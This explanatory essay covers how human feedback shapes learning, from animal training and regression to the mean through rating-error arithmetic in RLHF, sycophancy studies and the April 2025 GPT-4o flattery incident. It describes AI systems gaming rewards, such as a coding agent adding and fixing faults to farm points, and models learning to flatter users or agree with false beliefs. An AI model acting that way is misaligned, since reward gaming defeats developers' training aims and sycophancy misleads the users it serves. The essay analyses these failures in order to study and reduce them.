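| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise it for the same step that others criticized. A dispenser programmed to reward that step would have rewarded every dog that took it.

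MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an advantage, the reward minus a baseline. Suppose the route across the green is worth 0, the roundabout route 0.5 and the shortest permitted route 1. The roundabout route has an advantage of about +0.5 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green, because its baseline is close to 0, but about −0.5 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest permitted route, because its baseline is close to 1. The advantage of the shortest permitted route shrinks towards 0 as the dog adopts it, which would explain why people praise a behaviour less once it is learned.

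The model explains the change from praise to criticism, but it doesn't fit all the ratings. It predicts a rating near zero for a dog that repeats its usual roundabout route, but people criticised that dog at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing its route with the best one, which they knew, as well as with the dog's habits.

A program that treats each rating as a fixed measure of an action's worth will lower its estimate as praise fades, and may abandon something it had learned correctly. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of this with a robot. Their alternative, COACH, uses each rating directly as an advantage, so the behaviour stays the same when praise stops. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

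Feedback of this kind differs from a fixed schedule, but it may teach just as well. Animal trainers do much the same thing when they reward a rough attempt at first and later only a better one.

### Why punishment can seem to work better

A trainer also has to judge whether the feedback worked, and chance can make punishment look more effective than it is. In a well-known story, Daniel Kahneman was teaching flight instructors that reward improves performance more than punishment does. One objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised a clean manoeuvre and better after he screamed at them for a bad one.

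The instructor's observation was probably accurate, but it didn't show that screaming worked. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky explained it as *regression to the mean*. An unusually good or bad performance is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be closer to average, whatever the instructor does.

Suppose the quality of each landing is a die roll, unaffected by feedback, and the instructor praises every six and screams after every one. The roll after a six is lower five times out of six, and the roll after a one is higher five times out of six, so praise appears to harm the cadets and screaming appears to help them.

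Scores can fall after praise and rise after screaming even when praise helps and screaming hurts. Suppose praise raises the next score by half a point and screaming lowers it by half a point. The score then falls by two points on average after a praised six, to 4, and rises by two points on average after a one met with screaming, to 3. To find the real effects, the instructor would have to praise some excellent landings, say nothing after others and compare the landings that followed, then do the same with screaming and terrible landings.

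Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested the prediction that leaders would learn to regard punishment as more effective than reward. In their field experiment, the subordinates' performance was entirely random, so neither reward nor punishment could improve it. The results partly supported the prediction.

The illusion pushes people towards punishment, but Sophie's trainers leaned towards reward, so such experience doesn't override everyone's habits and beliefs. The impression that punishment works can also be correct. The maze trainer who got a response only from the punishment key may well have been right, because far-sighted robots in that maze did better with less reward. But a trainer's general impression from watching what happens after punishment is poor evidence that it works, unless there is also a comparison like the instructor's.

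### What carries over to RLHF

None of these learners was a language model, so we can only infer their relevance to RLHF. Standard RLHF avoids some of the difficulties of training them. A person watching a moving robot typically responds 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, so the software has to estimate which action the feedback is about. In RLHF, the rater judges a specific written response, so no such estimate is needed.

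Rating a whole response once also removes the loop, because the model can't collect the same approval again. Training a reward model would not prevent loops by itself, since Knox and Stone's programs also learned to predict their trainers' rewards before maximising them.

Loops can return when developers train a model as an agent and reward its individual steps. Suppose a coding agent with one fault left to fix earns +1 for each fault it fixes and −0.5 for each one it introduces, and the task ends when no faults are left. If training allows 21 steps and doesn't discount later rewards, the agent can introduce and fix a new fault ten times before fixing the original one, earning 6 points instead of 1. A time limit reduces the gain from looping but doesn't remove it.

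Developers could deduct a full point for each new fault, so that adding a fault and then fixing it earns nothing. They could also score only the finished program, as is standard, but then the penalty for a failed attempt can also apply to its good steps. This happened to useful searches by the search agents that Deng and colleagues trained.

Changing standards are a problem if developers combine ratings from different stages of training. A mediocre answer might get four stars out of five when the model is poor and two when it is good. A reward model trained on all the ratings would learn a score in between, which might not match the raters' current standard. Comparisons are less affected. The mediocre answer beats a poor one early on and loses to a good one later, and both results fit a score of 0 for the poor answer, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 1 for the good one.

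Comparisons also remove part of raters' bias towards approval. Subtracting a baseline corrects for a rater who adds a star to every answer, but it can't recover the difference between two answers that a generous rater has given five stars each. Asking which answer is better makes the rater choose between them. Comparisons don't help when the rater is more generous to one answer than the other. For example, the rater may choose the answer that sounds friendlier even when it is worse.

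## Rating errors and the reliability of approval

A rater who picks the friendlier of two answers when it is the worse one gives that answer a *false approval* and the better one a *false rejection*. A food dispenser on an intermittent schedule produces only something like false rejection. It withholds many pellets that the rat has earned, but it never releases one for a wrong response, such as scratching the wall. Experiments with intermittent schedules are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a rater who sometimes rewards the wrong response.

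### Consequences that don't depend on the act

The extreme case is a reward that has nothing to do with behaviour. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described hungry pigeons that got food at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. One bird that had developed a side-to-side hop made over 10,000 hops after the food stopped.

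Later research has cast doubt on this explanation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review experiments in which different pigeons developed similar habits, such as circling away from the food hopper and then stepping and bobbing near it. These look more like a pigeon's ordinary search for food than like habits formed because food happened to follow them. In other experiments, pigeons first learned to peck a key for food and then got food on a timer, whether or not they pecked. They often almost stopped pecking, although some pecks must still have come just before food. People aren't especially prone to the effect. When 20 students were given three levers that did nothing, only three of the students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

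Skinner's explanation fits a policy gradient better than it seems to have fit the pigeons. A policy gradient makes an approved response more likely even if the approval was an accident, and only other ratings can correct the mistake.

*Fixed-Ratio Punishment* (Azrin, Holz and Hake, 1963) compared unreliable with consistent punishment in pigeons. Punishing every nth peck suppressed pecking more slowly and less completely than punishing every peck, but the pigeons pecked less even when only every thousandth peck brought a shock.

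People may also fail to work out which act brought the punishment. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, tested 135 psychology students with a game called "Planets and Pirates". Players clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two rounds, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points several seconds later. Clicks on the other planet attracted only harmless ships.

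By the end, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet, while the other 92 showed no reliable preference. The two groups equally disliked losing points, and both knew which kind of ship attacked. But the second group hadn't learned that their own clicks on one planet brought that ship. They kept clicking on both planets and on average gained almost nothing.

*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up in which researchers told players the rule before the last round. Of 167 players, 34 had already learned to avoid the dangerous planet, 92 began to avoid it once they knew the rule, and 41 still largely failed to. Another experiment varied how often the punishment came while keeping the expected loss the same. Players who had a 40% chance of attracting a ship that took 10% of their points avoided the dangerous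 planet more than players who had a 10% chance of losing 40%. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) found the same with 267 people from 24 countries.

These experiments don't show that people learn less from punishment than from reward. Half of all clicks earned points, whereas attacks were rarer and came later, and nobody tested a reward that was equally hard to trace to its cause.

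Training applies each penalty to the response that was rated, but the penalty can still fall on good steps within a bad response. Rare, large penalties also make training noisier than frequent, small ones. A penalty of 4 points on 10% of bad responses and a penalty of 1 point on 40% both average 0.4 points, but the first has six times the variance. Training would need about six times as many samples to estimate the average equally well.

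### How random errors shrink the reward

Let α be the false-approval rate, the share of bad responses that a rater approves, and β the false-rejection rate, the share of good responses that the rater rejects. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noisy rewards with the same two rates and combines them into a single number.

If an approval earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, a good response earns 1 − β on average and a bad one earns α. The gap between them is

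(1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

If an approval earns 0 and a rejection earns −1, a good response averages −β and a bad one averages −(1 − α). The gap is again 1 − α − β, so errors weaken approval and disapproval equally.

| Source of reward | Good responses rewarded | Bad responses rewarded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispenser that rewards every good act | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Intermittent schedule | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
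| Noisy rater, α = β = 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Clock that ignores behaviour | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The noisy rater produces a larger gap than this intermittent schedule, but also rewards some bad acts, which never happens on the schedule.

If raters make random errors, approving bad responses at rate α and rejecting good ones at rate β, a true reward r (1 for good, 0 for bad) becomes α + (1 − α − β)r on average. The constant α cancels out of the expected policy gradient update, leaving the correct update multiplied by 1 − α − β. With α and β both at 0.2, the expected update is 60% of its correct size but still points in the right direction. If α + β is greater than 1, the update points in the opposite direction.

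When the gap is zero, the expected update is also zero, but one response can still get ahead by chance and its lead can grow, as happened between two equally correct responses. The model could therefore pick up an arbitrary habit during training, much as Skinner thought his pigeons had.

### How often an approval is wrong

Even if a rater makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, one kind of label can be far more reliable than the other. Suppose α and β are both 0.2, and only 10 of 100 responses are good. The rater approves 8 of the good responses and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so 18 of the 26 approvals are wrong. The rater rejects the other 2 good responses and 72 bad ones, so only 2 of the 74 rejections are wrong.

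| Share of responses that are good | Approvals that are wrong | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 3% | 69% |

By this arithmetic, rejections are more reliable than approvals when a model is usually wrong, and less reliable when it is usually right. As a model improves during training, approvals can therefore become the more reliable label even if the raters don't change.

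However, approval, the less dependable label, also carries more information when it is correct. Information theory measures the surprise of a fact that had probability p as log₂(1/p) *bits*. If 10% of responses are good, learning for certain that a response is good provides 3.3 bits, and learning that it is bad provides 0.15. Rating errors reduce both figures. An approval then raises the chance that a response is good from 10% to 31%, which provides 1.6 bits if the approval is correct. A rejection raises the chance that the response is bad from 90% to 97%, which provides 0.1 bits if the rejection is correct.

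Neither consideration favours one label in the expected policy-gradient update, because the update is the same for approved-only and rejected-only training and rating errors shrink it by the same factor in both. They matter more when a developer keeps a fixed set of approved responses and trains a model to imitate them. In the example, 69% of that set would be bad, but imitating it would still be an improvement because its share of good responses would be three times that of the model's own output.

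### Measuring raters' errors

Nobody knows α and β for most human ratings, because questions such as which of two emails reads better have no answer key. Developers can still measure how often raters agree. OpenAI's InstructGPT team reported that the raters who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

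chance of agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies an error rate, e, of about 16%. Taking the majority choice of five such raters would reduce it to about 3%.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Raters may disagree because their tastes differ, in which case neither has made a mistake. They may also share a mistake, as when a team who all enjoy flattery agree perfectly while approving the wrong answers. A majority vote would not correct that, because it only reduces errors that raters make independently.

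Raters can also make one kind of error more often than another, for instance by favouring whichever response appears first. For comparisons, this may matter less than it seems. If the better response is equally likely to appear first or second, a rater who errs 10% of the time when it appears first and 30% when it appears second errs 20% of the time overall. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, unequal error rates in preference labels carry the same risk as equal ones.

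### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have tested how much errors matter by deliberately corrupting the labels in training with verifiable rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), results in most settings stayed close to those with clean labels when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%.

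*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the more pessimistic finding that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30% and no safe threshold. With every label wrong, accuracy was 11.4% lower on AIME and 8.6% lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels. The model's reasoning also became about 30% shorter.

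The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since a drop in performance can be measurable and still leave the model close to the result with clean labels. The effect of wrong labels depends on which wrong answers they contain, not only on the percentage that are wrong. If the answer key gives a number that the model never produces, every attempt gets the same score and GRPO makes no update, but if the key gives a mistake that the model often makes, training reinforces that mistake.

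False approvals appear to do more harm than false rejections. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied models that learn from rewards they generate themselves, and varied the mix of the two errors while keeping the total the same. Training suffered much more when false approvals predominated. Errors that depended on the model's own behaviour were also substantially worse than errors that didn't.

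The formula 1 − α − β can't explain this, because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. It also assumes that the rater is equally likely to approve any bad response, but a real rater may approve one type of bad response nearly every time. Training then makes that type more common, which raises the false-approval rate.

Suppose again that 10% of responses are good, the rater approves 80% of them, and the overall false-approval rate starts at 20%. In one case, the rater has a 20% chance of approving each bad response. In the other, a fifth of the bad responses are convincing, and the rater approves all of those and none of the rest. In each round, a developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of responses that the rater approved.

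| | Good responses, random errors | Good responses, convincing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 31% | 31% |
| After two rounds | 64% | 26% |
| After three rounds | 88% | 22% |

Although the two cases look identical after the first round, every bad response left in the second case is convincing, so the rater approves all of them and the false-approval rate reaches 100%. The share of good responses then falls because the rater still rejects a fifth of them.

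*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect with an automatic checker that accepted numerical answers near the true value. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checker made fewer false approvals at the start but led to worse models, because training could push the model steadily in one direction. With both checkers, the false-approval rate ended near 100%. A checker's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts the damage it will do.

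A false rejection usually causes less trouble of this kind. If a rater always rejects one sort of good answer, training moves the model towards other answers, some of which may also be good.

### When raters approve of agreement

Raters of chatbots can make a systematic error when a user is mistaken, because a response that agrees with the user can be more pleasant to read than one that corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the agreeable response, training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

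Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer responses that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful responses.

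They then used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, a reward model that learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it gives higher scores to detailed responses, since the brief corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

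Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each pair went to five people who hadn't stated the misconception themselves, so their mistakes weren't just a matter of liking agreement with their own views. Some workers presumably couldn't tell which response was true.

Training can greatly amplify a modest preference of this kind. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than correction. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time.

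More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 0.2, but they wouldn't remove it. By contrast, if the raters preferred the correction 55% of the time, training would reduce agreement to about 3%, even though the raters would still be wrong in 45% of comparisons. Even frequent errors do limited damage as long as they don't outnumber the correct choices on the same kind of question.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training with an idealised reward model, one that has learned from unlimited data, increases agreement with false beliefs if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The average depends on how strong raters' preferences are as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose an agreeing response beats nine out of ten possible corrections by 60% to 40%, but loses to the tenth by 99% to 1%.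 The average score still slightly favours correction, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

To find out how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts in which the user was wrong, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

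The proposed remedy is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. It requires a program that can detect when the user's belief is false and when the response agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues warn that such detectors also make errors, and that training might exploit those errors.

Agreement isn't always a mistake, which complicates all these measurements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both whether a response agreed with the user and whether it should have. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

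| Preference dataset | All claims | True factual claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of raters' apparent preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. A model might still learn the simpler rule that agreement earns reward, and apply it when the user is wrong.

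The large figure for false moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Voters there are users of an open website who may be judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake. The figure fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, since the three datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

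Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that it was present before the reinforcement-learning stage of Claude 2's training, and that this stage increased some forms but not all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. AI judges can introduce sycophancy too. When a judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, the model trained on its scores agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions downplayed them.

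### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

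The same bias could affect the tests meant to catch the problem, because more approval from users can't reveal an error that their approval caused. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response.

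This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings. The new signal also included disapproval, so the case isn't evidence against approval alone. A user who dislikes being corrected can give the correction a thumbs-down, which pushes the model towards agreement just as a thumbs-up for flattery does.

### Whether rejections are more dependable

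Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, contrary to what animal trainers teach, that developers should rely mainly on what people reject, because preferences are harder to specify. Whether one answer is better than another depends on accuracy, tone, length, the user's knowledge and other factors that affect one another. A comparison reduces these to a single choice, which still reflects superficial features such as agreement with the user. Cheng claims that a prohibition such as "do not fabricate citations" is simpler because it either applies or doesn't, a rater can check it separately, and it stays the same in every context. As prohibitions accumulate, they should rule out more responses until nearly all that remain are acceptable.

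Part of this argument is sound. Cheng cites the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, but no number of confirming cases proves it. In the same way, a rater who finds one invented citation knows that the response is faulty, but a rater who finds none may have missed one. Suppose raters find the fault in 80% of bad responses and never find fault with a good one. Then α is 0.2 and β is 0, so every rejection is correct, but if only 10% of responses are good, 64% of approvals are wrong.

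That advantage depends on β being very low. If 90% of responses are good and raters catch 80% of the bad ones, most rejections are correct only when β is below about 9%. OpenAI says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which would fit a low β, but gives no figure. The advantage also comes from being able to check for a specific fault rather than from disapproval itself. If the right answer to a sum is 12, a program can approve 12 as reliably as it can reject 13.

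Preferences and rejections also differ less than Cheng suggests, because preferring one response means rejecting another. When a rater chooses flattery over a correction, training makes the correction less likely. Cheng's main model for training on prohibitions is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which an AI system judges responses against written principles. The judgements used for training also include preferences between responses.

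Many prohibitions depend on context too. Telling a stranger someone's home address reveals private information, but reading a user's own address back to them may be what they asked for. A rule against agreeing with the user would be wrong whenever the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures illustrate. A true factual statement can also become false, as when a country elects a new president.

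Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids advice on drug doses and another forbids leaving a user in an emergency without instructions. If the user needs to know how much of an antidote to take, every response breaks one of the rules. Where the rules don't conflict, a refusal often satisfies them all. "I can't help with that" contains no malware, invented citations, private data or false statements, but it isn't an acceptable answer to most questions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

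Cheng's evidence comes from existing work, not new experiments. Several of the methods cited also make some responses more likely, and rejected-only training failed on problems the model almost never solved. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues in claiming that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but they found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including two versions of Claude. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer, and GPT-4 was least affected when users suggested an answer.

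Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic and write shorter responses because they know more about what to leave out. Shapira and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Tang and colleagues' experiments don't support a link between rejection and brevity, since responses grew longer under rejected-only training.

Cheng's most practical suggestion is to ask raters "what is wrong?" instead of "which is better?" This could help when the rater is independent and has time to check, because someone who must point to a false sentence can't reject a correction just for its tone. It would help less with the ratings OpenAI used in April 2025, because a user who believes a misconception can answer the new question by pointing to the sentence that corrects it.
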